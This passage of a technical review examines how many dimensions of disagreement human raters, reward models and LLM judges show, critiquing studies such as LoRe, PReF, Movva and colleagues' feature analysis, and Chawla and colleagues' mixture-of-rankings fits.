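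For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when every label comes from a different rater. This works well for representing a population, but it isn't enough to predict individual raters, because one choice is too little to learn a rater's taste.

### Four choices per rater

LoRe's gain on PRISM is its largest on data from real people and the hardest to explain. The 643 training raters made about 2,470 choices, while even the shared reward has 4,096 coefficients. A linear model with more coefficients than training choices can normally reproduce all of them, whatever the raters' tastes. No two PRISM raters judged the same item, so no two labels contradict each other. LoRe therefore doesn't need a second basis score to fit the training data.

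A new rater's weights are estimated from about four choices. Suppose raters split into two equally large camps that want opposite things in every pair, and each rater sides with their own camp with the same probability. A model that guesses a rater's camp from four choices can predict 71% of their further choices only if that probability is at least 78%. So four choices can be enough in principle if the same dispute divides raters on nearly every pair.

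PRISM is unlikely to fit this description. Its raters wrote their own prompts on many topics, and the shared reward predicts 61% of new raters' choices, which it couldn't do if every pair split the population evenly. The required 78% is also close to the 80% consistency implied by the retest in which ten people judged response pairs twice, so a single dispute would have to account for almost everything stable in people's choices.

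Bose and colleagues report that LoRe became steadily more accurate for new raters as those raters supplied more choices. The gain could come from learning each rater's tastes or from finding basis scores that work better for everyone. LoRe fits each new rater's weights separately, so it needs several choices from each rater to find the better basis scores, even if they are the same for all raters. A more direct test would give every rater the weights of another rater chosen at random. If accuracy stayed at 71%, the gain would have nothing to do with personal taste.

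The shared reward's results are puzzling too. It was right more often for the training raters (64.0% of the time) than for the new ones (61.0%), although it has no information about who is choosing. Perhaps it learned something about the topics that PRISM raters return to across conversations. PAL, the ideal-point model, was right 70.8% of the time for training raters but only 59.0% for new ones, so it had no advantage over the shared reward in the second group. LoRe reached 71.0% for both groups.

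The number of basis scores could have helped to explain the result, but Bose and colleagues don't report which values they picked by validation. Validation also can't determine this number very precisely, because an accuracy near 70% on 2,500 held-out choices has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is probably more than the difference in accuracy between five basis scores and six.

### A second test of the same models

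Lee and colleagues later compared LoRe with a shared reward again while testing their variational version. They trained all the parameters of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, instead of only a final layer.

| Dataset | Original: shared | Original: LoRe | Re-run: shared | Re-run: LoRe | Re-run: variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | 86.4% | 93.8% | 90.4% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
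| PersonalLLM, least diverse | 93.2% | 96.0% | 94.7% | 92.6% | 96.6% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 choices | 63.7% | 66.5% | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

In a re-run, LoRe's gain on PRISM vanished, and its gain on Reddit TL;DR shrank to 0.8 points with 150 choices per training rater and 1.8 points with 100. The re-run wasn't an exact repeat, because the original embeddings came from a model already trained on preference data. Still, a gain of 8.5 points that depends so heavily on the underlying model is poor evidence about the raters.

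The re-run doesn't show that PRISM's raters all have the same tastes, either. LoRe also lost to the shared reward on PersonalLLM, where the users certainly differ, so a factorised model can evidently miss dimensions that exist.

The variational version beat the shared reward on every dataset, by 1.7 points on PRISM and 2.0 on Reddit TL;DR. These gains are modest and depend on training details. When Lee and colleagues removed either the adjustment that moves uncertain predictions towards 50% or the term that keeps the basis scores' bell curves apart, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the shared reward.

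Accuracy for new raters also depends heavily on how a method estimates their weights. In the most diverse PersonalLLM setting, PReF was right 94.4% of the time for training users but only 81.1% for new ones, while the variational version reached 95.1% for new users. Both models describe a user as a weighted sum of basis scores, so the difference is weak evidence of how many dimensions the users have.

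Accuracy only measures whether a predicted probability falls on the right side of 50%. Lee and colleagues also report log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. Always predicting 50% gives a log loss of 0.693. On PRISM, the shared reward had a log loss of 0.686 and the variational version 0.635. On Reddit TL;DR with 150 choices, the figures were 0.728 and 0.720. Both models picked the right response more than 60% of the time there, but their score gaps were too large, which made their log loss worse than always predicting 50%. Anyone who counts dimensions from the size of raters' score gaps would need to check the gaps first.

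### Accuracy as basis scores are added

PReF's predictions for simulated PRISM raters levelled off at six basis scores in an experiment where each new user made 40 choices. Shenfeld and colleagues say that more basis scores capture finer differences between users but take more choices to estimate. With 400 choices per user, the predictions might have kept improving beyond six basis scores.

The PReF paper also uses a synthetic dataset in which each user's preferences are known. A language model simulated 84 users, each with two traits from a list of seven attributes, such as length, formality and humour. One user might want concise, serious answers, while another might want rude, verbose ones. These users can differ along seven dimensions, and PReF used eight basis scores.

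To interpret what PReF had learned, Shenfeld and colleagues found the main directions in which its scores for the responses varied and asked GPT-4 to name the difference between the two ends of each. Names such as "informal versus formal" matched some of the original attributes. But these directions describe how responses differ, so they don't confirm that the model had found seven dimensions along which users differ.

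A further test used the same basis scores with 28 volunteers, mostly from science and engineering departments at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer made 15 choices, from which PReF estimated their weights. In 15 further comparisons, they chose between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a version revised to suit those weights. Volunteers preferred the revised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). Some nearly always preferred it, while others were close to indifferent.

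But the volunteers may all have liked the same kind of revision. If most of them wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o gives, a revision based on their average taste would also have won. Showing some volunteers answers tailored to another volunteer would have tested whether the individual tailoring mattered.

Barreto and colleagues tested their reward-feature model on 500 simulated raters not used in training. With 32 learned features and only ten choices per new rater, the model was correct about 70% of the time. Ten choices can't determine 32 weights, so the model must have predicted well without precise estimates of most of them. This is one reason accuracy is an imprecise way to count the dimensions of a rater's taste.

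The model's advantage was less clear in two further comparisons. On choices simulated from UltraFeedback's own ratings, it scored 61.6%, practically the same as the 61.5% reported for the more flexible VPL. When public reward models were used as the raters, it matched or beat a shared reward in most cases. For that test, Barreto and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least three reward models dissented from the majority, which leaves more disagreement to learn than ordinary pairs contain.

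### Features with names

A gain in accuracy doesn't show what the raters disagree about. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for features that people can interpret, then measured which ones individual annotators disagree on. They analysed seven datasets and left out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths problems.

For each pair, Movva and colleagues subtracted one response's embedding from the other's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a long list of numbers with a few active features and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. Each dataset got its own autoencoder with 32 features, of which four are active in an average pair. A language model described each feature after seeing five pairs that strongly activated it. A second language model applied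 each description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues kept only the features whose descriptions matched the features' activity significantly better than chance.

The autoencoder's training data doesn't include which response won, so its 32 features describe the responses rather than preferences. Movva and colleagues chose 32 because larger numbers produced redundant features that were harder to interpret and hardly improved predictions.

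They then used the 32 features to predict people's choices and compared the predictions with those of a fine-tuned reward model. They measured both by AUC, the chance that a model scores a pair in which the first response won above a pair in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. In the table, HH-RLHF is a set of comparisons from Anthropic about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the Reddit data come from votes on comments, not from TL;DR.

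| Dataset | Reward model | 32 features | Share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit comments | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The shares average 67%, so a few readable features account for most of what a reward model can predict, except in HH-RLHF. The features also resemble the reasons people give. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and a language-model judge found that 60% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

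The same feature can help a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes raise a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LM Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF. On LM Arena, a response that refuses the request wins 31 percentage points less often, and people often pick a harmful or sexual answer instead. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LM Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, the safety-test accuracy of a reward model trained on the data rose from 9% to 46%.

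Such contrasts between datasets aren't dimensions of disagreement, because the prompts and responses differ as well as the people. To measure disagreement, Movva and colleagues used data from the identified annotators in Community Alignment.

### Which features divide the annotators

For each feature, they fitted a random-slope model that also controlled for length. They ran a separate regression for every annotator with enough choices, then estimated how much the true slopes differ between annotators after allowing for the error in each regression. The table lists the five most divisive features and one of the least divisive. It shows the change in log-odds when each feature increases by one standard deviation.

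| Feature | Average slope | Spread between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 |
| Emphasis on outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 |

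Annotators disagree notably about whether prose is better than lists. If one response is a standard deviation higher on prose and the two are otherwise equal, an average annotator picks it 41% of the time, while annotators one standard deviation to either side of the average pick it 31% and 51% of the time. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. For practical suggestions versus critique, an average of 0.39 and a spread of 0.22 imply that only about 4% of annotators prefer critique, so annotators differ mostly in how strongly they prefer suggestions.

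Some of the spread may come from differences in consistency instead of taste, since more consistent annotators have larger slopes on every feature. If consistency were the only difference between people, each feature's spread would be proportional to its average slope. The results partly fit this pattern. The five most divisive features all have large average slopes, and the five least divisive have averages close to zero.

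For practical suggestions, the spread in annotators' slopes is 56% of the average slope. Even if differences in consistency explained all of that spread, that much variation in consistency would account for about half the variance in the sustainability slopes and only a quarter of the variance in the slopes for prose and lists, so people do differ in their taste for lists.

The five divisive features could easily come from two underlying tastes, or even one, rather than five separate dimensions. Movva and colleagues fitted a separate model for each feature, so they estimated 31 variances but none of the 465 covariances between features. The first two features are both about structure, and the same annotators may well feel strongly about both. The other three all contrast practical help with wider concerns.

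Differences between groups provide some evidence for at least two dimensions. If all these tastes lay on a single dimension, any two groups of annotators would differ on the five features in the same proportions. But the effect of using prose rather than lists varied with age, education and gender but not significantly with politics, while the effects of sustainability and spiritual reflections varied with politics. However, the tests treat an annotator's many choices as if they came from different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Where the tests found no significant difference, there may still be a small one.

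The ranking of features by spread is fairly stable. When Movva and colleagues split the annotators into two random halves and ranked the features separately in each, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77.

They then tested whether an annotator's taste for lists carries over to new conversations. They trained a shared model on the annotators who had made the fewest choices. For each of the others, they adjusted only the slope for prose against lists, starting from the shared value and using 1 to 16 of the annotator's conversations. With 16 conversations, AUC on the annotator's remaining conversations rose by up to 1.1%. With only a few conversations, the gain was larger if they chose ones whose responses differed strongly in format.

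The gain is small but statistically significant, and unlike LoRe's it has an obvious meaning. A small gain is expected because the feature is active in only 16% of pairs, and on the rest an annotator's taste for lists doesn't affect the prediction. Even on a pair that splits the annotators evenly and differs by one standard deviation in format, knowing every annotator's exact slope would raise accuracy only from 50% to about 58%. If the spread of slopes were 0.22, accuracy would reach 54%.

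### How many dimensions prediction supports

The number of dimensions that predicts best depends on how many choices each rater has made. Suppose raters' slopes for some feature have a spread of τ. A model that gives everyone the average slope has an average squared error of τ². A model that fits each rater's own slope from *n* choices has a squared error of at least about 4/*n*, the square of the standard error of 2/√*n* that applied to a single weight earlier. Fitting a personal slope therefore helps only when

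$$n > \frac{4}{\tau^2}$$

For prose versus lists, that means about 23 choices per rater. A spread of 0.22 requires 83 choices, and a spread of 0.07 requires more than 800. The median Community Alignment annotator made 67. If a researcher kept adding personal slopes until predictions for such an annotator stopped improving, they would probably stop at one, even though the annotators differ in other ways.

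Movva and colleagues partly address this limit by pulling each annotator's slope towards the average, more strongly when the annotator has made fewer choices. Personal slopes then don't worsen predictions on average, but they capture only a share τ²/(τ² + 4/*n*) of the differences between people. With 16 choices, the share is 41% for the taste for lists and 16% for a dimension with a spread (τ) of 0.22. With four choices, as in LoRe's test on PRISM, the shares are 15% and 5%. A gain of 8.5 points from so little information would require PRISM's raters to differ in taste much more than Community Alignment's annotators appear to.

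The number of dimensions that gives the best predictions can also be higher than the true number. For example, the reward-feature model needed 32 learned features for simulated raters who differed on 13. A model may also use extra basis scores to predict what all raters like, which improves accuracy without teaching the model anything about disagreement.

For real raters, prediction results firmly support only one dimension, whether a rater prefers lists or prose. A second, whether a rater prefers practical advice or answers about wider values, is plausible because it is linked to politics, but it is weaker, and nobody has shown that it improves predictions. The larger counts, six basis scores in PReF and 32 features in the reward-feature model, come from simulated raters.

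Reddit TL;DR would be a good place to look for weaker dimensions. It has about 4,000 choices per rater, so even a spread of 0.06 would be worth fitting with half of them held out for testing. The data could reveal fine differences between the 40 raters' tastes in summaries, but not how common such differences are.

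## Reward models and language-model judges as raters

Reward models avoid the missing and inconsistent ratings that make human preference data hard to analyse. They can score any number of responses, so the table of raters and responses needs no gaps. They also give a response the same score every time, so none of the disagreement between two reward models is noise. Language-model judges can fill the table just as completely, but a judge usually samples its words at random, so it may choose differently when given the same pair again. Some of the disagreement between judges can therefore be noise.

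### Ten reward models and a whole vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols from which a language model builds text. The reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and came from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Those built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens each, and those built on Gemma 2 scored about 256,000.

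Even two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. One, built on Gemma 2, gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The other, built on Llama 3.2, gave its highest score to "freedom" and its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

To compare the ten reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The site had combined 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 visitors into one ranking of some 7,500 topics. The models scored the same topics as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.55 with each other, but only 0.29 with the human ranking (range 0.22 to 0.39).

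These are Kendall correlations, which measure the share of topic pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, two reward models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, and a reward model matched the human ranking on just under 65%.

The difference between the human and model rankings might mean that one dimension separates models from people. Visitors ranked the universe first, while five of the ten models ranked unconditional love first. But the visitors also saw pictures and answered a differently worded question. Part of the mismatch is also noise in the human ranking, because some topics had appeared in only six comparisons. And because that ranking pools everyone's choices, it can't be used to measure how often two visitors agree. A typical visitor might match the pooled ranking no better than a reward model does.

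### What the axes of a map can mean

Christian and colleagues mapped the ten models with multidimensional scaling, which places the models on a plane so that the distances between them match a given set of distances as closely as possible. They based the given distances on the Kendall correlations between the models' vocabulary rankings.

Suppose the distance between two models were the ordinary geometric distance between their lists of scores. Such a map would then need as many dimensions as there are dimensions of disagreement to reproduce every distance exactly, because anything that all models score alike adds nothing to the distances. Ten models can need up to nine dimensions, a limit that also applies to users simulated as mixtures of ten reward models. Christian and colleagues used two dimensions to be able to draw the map, so their choice isn't evidence that two are enough.

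A map based on raw scores would mostly reflect each model's scoring scale, because one model's vocabulary scores had a variance of about 12 and another's less than 0.001. Rank correlations remove the scale, but the number of dimensions then depends on how we turn a correlation into a distance. Suppose model B reverses model A's ranking of 10% of pairs, and model C reverses those pairs and another 10%. If the distance is the share of reversed pairs, B is 0.1 from both A and C, and A is 0.2 from C, so the three models lie on a line with B in the middle. If the distance is the square root of that share, the squared distances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. By Pythagoras's theorem, the models then form a right-angled triangle, which needs two dimensions.

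As with maps of legislators, rotating this map doesn't change the distances between models, so the axes have no meaning of their own and only the distances can be interpreted. Models tended to lie near others of similar size and near those with the same developer or base model (the language model they started from).

To separate these influences, Christian and colleagues used regression to predict the correlation between two models from their similarity in base model, developer, size and RewardBench position. Each similarity was a significant predictor alone. When all four were included, similarity in RewardBench position accounted for nearly all the explained variation, and only base model added a little more. Their preferred regression used only these two predictors and explained 80% of the variation.

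Ten models are too few to separate the causes reliably. Models ranked close together often share a size and base model, since the top three are all 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and the next three are all 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The 80% figure would also be weaker evidence if the regression included each model's perfect correlation with itself. Still, the results make it plausible that reward models inherit some of their differences from their base models rather than from the people who labelled the preference data.

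A researcher would have to test specific response features, such as length, to find out what an axis means. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems, each with an incorrect answer and a correct one. The correct answer was either about as long as the incorrect one or much longer, at 477 words on average. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was long, while several recent models picked it less often. Fein and colleagues note that the developers of the recent models had chosen training data to remove a preference for long answers, which may have produced a preference for short ones. The older model and these recent models therefore differ in the direction of their preference on length, as Ruth and Paul do.

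All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to one that began with an expression of doubt. This shared bias adds to their disagreement only to the extent that its strength varies among them.

The vocabulary map can't show a length axis, because every answer is one token long. It also gives the same weight to "love" as to a code fragment that no chatbot would produce as an answer. As with human raters, the choice of responses limits which dimensions can appear.

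Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may value several attributes of an answer, because the scores for answers to "what is the best thing ever?" and "what is the worst thing ever?" aren't mirror images. Some answers, such as "depends", score well on both questions. However, this pattern concerns how well answers suit different prompts, and ten identical reward models would all show it without disagreeing.

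### One latent quality for a panel of judges

People who use language-model judges often ask several of them about the same pair and take a majority vote. Several studies from 2026 analyse judges' answers with item response models, the kind of model that also underlies the analysis of roll calls. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use one to estimate how reliable each majority verdict is. In their model, *p*ᵢⱼ꜀ is the probability that judge *j* gives to the first response of pair *i* under condition *c*, and

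$$\log\frac{p_{ijc}}{1-p_{ijc}} = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \varepsilon_{ijc},\qquad a_j>0$$

The number *q*ᵢ is the panel's shared preference on the pair. The sensitivity *a*ⱼ measures how strongly the judge follows it, and *b*ⱼ is the judge's own bias towards the response listed first in the data. The conditions are changes that shouldn't matter, such as showing the responses in the opposite order. Each one can shift the whole panel by δ꜀ and a particular judge by a further κⱼ꜀. The noise term ε captures everything else.

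The model assumes that every judge's preferences lie on a single scale. Under the original condition, subtracting the average over judges leaves

$$(a_j-\bar a)\,q_i + (b_j-\bar b)$$

plus noise. Judges can differ in how closely they follow the panel and in how far they lean towards the first response, but there is no term for a difference of taste.

Suppose the four invented raters were judges comparing pairs of responses. Each pair differs by one unit of accuracy, length or warmth, and the response with more of that quality is listed first half the time. A least-squares fit would give all four judges the same sensitivity and no bias. It would find a strong shared preference for the more accurate response and no shared preference on length or warmth. It would therefore treat Ruth's and Paul's opposite tastes as noise, although they are completely predictable.

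Requiring every judge to have a positive sensitivity assumes that no judge consistently likes what the panel dislikes. The requirement is sometimes presented as a way to stop the scale from flipping, but fixing the direction for one judge would be enough for that, just as political scientists can put one well-known conservative on the right.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, makes the same assumption in a model that combines judges' ratings on a several-point scale into one score:

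$$P(Y_{ij}\ge k)=\sigma(\alpha_j\theta_i-\beta_{jk}),\qquad \alpha_j>0$$

Here *Y*ᵢⱼ is judge *j*'s rating of response *i*, θᵢ is the response's latent quality, αⱼ is the judge's sensitivity, and the thresholds βⱼₖ describe how strict the judge is at each point on the scale. The fitting method pushes the sensitivity of uninformative judges towards zero, so they hardly affect the result.

In one test, Ahn added two artificial judges whose ratings mirrored those of real judges around the middle of the scale. On a set of news summaries, the correlation between the combined ratings and human ratings fell only from 0.554 to 0.535. This robustness is useful if the mirrored judges are wrong, but the model would also ignore a judge with a legitimate, opposite taste, because its ratings would look similar.

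The assumption seems reasonable when the task has a fairly clear standard of quality. Among 14 judges, Ahn found that those with higher sensitivities tended to agree better with people. The average correlation was between 0.65 and 0.82 on three datasets, although the model used no human ratings. Ahn fitted a separate scale for each quality the judges rated, such as fluency or relevance. A response can therefore be fluent and irrelevant, but the model still assumes that judges agree about what makes a response fluent.

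In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), the raters are versions of one judge's instructions, altered with typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. Each version gets its own positive sensitivity. Assuming a single quality is easier to justify here because all versions mean the same thing. The fit measures how consistent one judge is, so it provides no evidence about how many dimensions judges differ on.

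Ba and colleagues caution that *q*ᵢ is the panel's consensus and may be wrong. On votes from LM Arena, a majority of 17 judges chose a different response from the human visitor 34% of the time. Their method flags risky verdicts by combining signs such as a narrow consensus, a judge that the others fail to predict, and verdicts that change with the order of the responses. When they kept only the least risky half of the verdicts, the error rate averaged 14.7% over five datasets, compared with 17.4% for the best simpler method. One unanimous LM Arena verdict differed from the visitor's choice, but the method flagged it because changing the conditions had an unusually large effect. For chatbot answers, some of these "errors" may be differences of taste between the visitor and the panel, which a model with one scale can't identify.

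### What remains after the fit

If one quality isn't enough, the missing structure should appear in the residuals, the differences between the actual ratings and those the model expects. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, examined the residuals of 17 judges and eight people. Both groups rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. For rater *r*, summary *i* and rated quality *d*, the model sets the log-odds of giving a rating of *c* + 1 rather than *c* to

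$$\theta_i-(\rho_r+\delta_d+\tau_c)$$

The summary has a single overall quality θᵢ, whichever of the four criteria the rater is judging. The other terms are the rater's strictness ρᵣ, the difficulty δ_d of getting a high rating on that criterion, and the threshold τ꜀ between neighbouring ratings. Unlike the earlier models, this one gives all raters the same sensitivity.

Cong and colleagues fitted the model to each group separately. They defined residual hardness as the average absolute residual across a group's raters for each combination of summary and rated quality. The table gives rank correlations between the human and model panels.

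| Panels compared | Overall quality | Residual hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All eight people and all 17 judges | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All eight people and the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Three experts and the same seven judges | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The experts and larger judges agreed fairly well on which summaries were good, but the model's predictions failed on different cases for the two groups. The difference was clearest for consistency and coherence. A case counts as hard here if its residual hardness was above the group's median. By that measure, 75% of consistency ratings were hard for the judges and 51% for the experts. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Cong and colleagues suggest that checking a summary against its source is difficult for language models, while people may apply more varied standards of coherence.

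Residuals can be large even when raters agree. Suppose every rater gives a summary 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency. If the model estimates only one quality value per summary, it might predict 3 for both, leaving residuals of +2 and −2 for every rater. These residuals would reflect two features of the response and no dimension of disagreement among raters.

Residual hardness uses absolute values, so a summary that half the judges rate two points too high and half rate two points too low gets the same value as one that all of them rate two points too high. Cong and colleagues also tried a model in which each rater can be stricter on some qualities than on others. The correlation between the panels' residual hardness stayed low, at 0.12, so these differences in strictness don't explain the mismatch.

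With few raters per case, noise alone could also keep the correlation low. Comparing the residual hardness of two halves of the human panel would show how high the correlation could be. The judges' ratings would allow a direct count of dimensions, because all 17 judges rated the same 6,400 cases. One could subtract the average rating for each case and look for patterns in the signed differences. However, errors shared by related models could produce several such patterns, creating false dimensions.

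### Cycles within a single model

Most users see only one sampled answer from a model, so it matters whether the model's choices vary around a stable ranking or come from several rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this with seven openly available models and four tasks of 50 items each. The models compared two items at a time and chose the funnier joke, the larger US city, the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about unavoidable accidents.

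Each model repeatedly judged all 1,225 pairs of the 50 items, with four versions of the instructions and both orders of the items. Randomly chosen letters labeled the items. For each pair, the team calculated how often item *i* beat item *j*.

If a model's choices come from one ranking plus noise, these win rates must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. When A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two rates. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. The rule holds when the win rate depends only on the difference between two scores and rises with it, because the score gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C.

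Chawla and colleagues averaged the violations over the set *T* of all groups of three items:

$$D=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\big(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\,0\big)$$

Within each group, *i* has the highest average win rate and *k* the lowest. Some violations will occur by chance because each win rate comes from a limited number of choices. To estimate how many, the team fitted a curve in which one item's win rate against another rises with the difference between their average win rates, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it.

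The observed violations were larger than chance would explain for nearly every model and task. They remained significant when the team kept the instructions and item order fixed, so variation in these can't be the whole cause. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

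Such a cycle can arise even when every individual's ranking is consistent. In the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century voting paradox, one third of voters rank three options A > B > C, one third B > C > A, and one third C > A > B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes.

Two exactly opposite rankings can do the same if one is more decisive. Suppose a judge follows a strong taste for long answers 40% of the time, with scores of 4, 0 and −4 for a long, a medium and a short response. It follows a mild taste for short answers the other 60% of the time, with scores of −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The Bradley–Terry formula gives these win rates:

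| Result | Strong taste for long answers | Mild taste for short answers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long beats medium | 98% | 23% | 53% |
| Medium beats short | 98% | 23% | 53% |
| Short beats long | Less than 0.1% | 92% | 55% |

Choices based on the strong taste are already almost completely reliable for neighbouring responses, so a larger gap hardly changes them. Choices based on the mild taste become much more reliable when the gap doubles, which is enough to reverse the overall result for the short and long responses. Both rankings order the responses by length, so this kind of cycle can arise with only one dimension of disagreement.

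A cycle doesn't prove that a model has several rankings, either. The model might compare two isotopes of the same element reliably but mostly guess between isotopes of different elements. The noise would then depend on the pair, and a single ranking could produce win rates that break the rule. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate correlated noise from multiple rankings.

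### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues explain the violations with a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. They assume that before each choice, the model draws one of up to five rankings, called components. Component *k* is drawn with probability πₖ and gives each item *i* a score θᵢₖ. The win rate is

$$p_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{5}\pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

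With probability αₖ the model ignores the scores and chooses at random, which allows for cases where it has no preference.

The latent-class models fitted to people keep each rater in one class for all their choices. Here the component can change from one choice to the next, so the fit uses only the win rate of each pair and can't show, for example, whether choices that favour children also tend to favour pregnant women. Five components have 254 free parameters, fewer than the 1,225 win rates, but separating the components relies on the assumed S-shaped curve. Two opposite and equally decisive rankings, each followed half the time, would produce the same win rates as guessing, as they do in pooled human choices.

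To summarise a fit, Chawla and colleagues calculate the effective number of components:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k\pi_k\log\pi_k\Big)$$

The effective number of components is 1 when one component produces all the choices, 2 when two produce half each, and 1.38 when they produce 90% and 10%. For people's choices in the Moral Machine, the components have weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives about 2.6. The table shows the results for all models. An asterisk marks a fit in which the estimation algorithm converged poorly.

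| Rater | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
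| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The number of components varies by subject within each model. Gemma 4 31B has one component for moral choices but about three for jokes, and OLMo 3 7B has almost five for cities but one for half-lives. DeepSeek-R1 has five for moral choices. Like classes of raters, these five could differ along up to four dimensions, or along only one if their scores lay on a line.

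Eight of the 28 model fits have an effective number of components of 1.00, but the model violated the transitivity rule in all eight. For Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine, violations exceeded chance by about 0.03 on average even with the instructions and order fixed. The mixture therefore does not account for all the inconsistency it was meant to explain, and violating the rule alone does not show that a model has several components.

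### Are the components values?

Chawla and colleagues interpret the components in the moral and joke tasks as different value systems. In the Moral Machine, the largest human component corresponds to protecting children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. The next largest is roughly the opposite, and corresponds to protecting doctors, executives and people who obey the law. Gemma 4 31B's only component resembles the first human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68, while Gemma 3 12B's two components resemble neither.

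Values do not seem to be the main source of components, because factual questions also need more than one. Across the seven models, the effective number of components averages 2.3 for city populations and 2.4 for half-lives, compared with 2.8 for moral choices and 2.0 for jokes. For example, DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third among the 50 cities in two components with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its largest component.

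For factual tasks, Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent mistakes about particular items. This explanation is plausible, but the same fitting method produced the moral and factual components, and only the subject of the task suggests calling the moral ones values and the factual ones mistakes. Moral components could also come from mistakes. The instructions are to choose whom to sacrifice, and a model that sometimes chose whom to save would have two opposite rankings. Asking both versions of the question and checking whether every component reverses would help rule this out.

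The highest counts are also the least certain. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, so a higher limit might have produced a larger number. Its narrow uncertainty range, 4.86 to 4.91, depends on the assumption that five components are enough. In simulations with one, two, three or five true components, the method worked well when there were few but less well when there were five. It also recovered components poorly when random choices dominated, or when there were many components with similar scores.

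Predicting unseen pairs is a better test. Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their win rates from the rest. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains for moral choices and half-lives. The gains for jokes and city populations were small or absent, so the high counts for some models on these tasks, such as OLMo's 4.86, deserve little confidence. The team compared the mixture only with single rankings, so a model with pair-dependent noise might predict just as well.

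The components might still show patterns that average rankings hide. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS have different overall rankings in the Moral Machine, but some of their components agree. With five components each, there are 25 pairs to compare, and if all the rankings were unrelated, the best match would typically still have a correlation of almost 0.3. A convincing match would have to be clearly stronger than that and appear again in new data.

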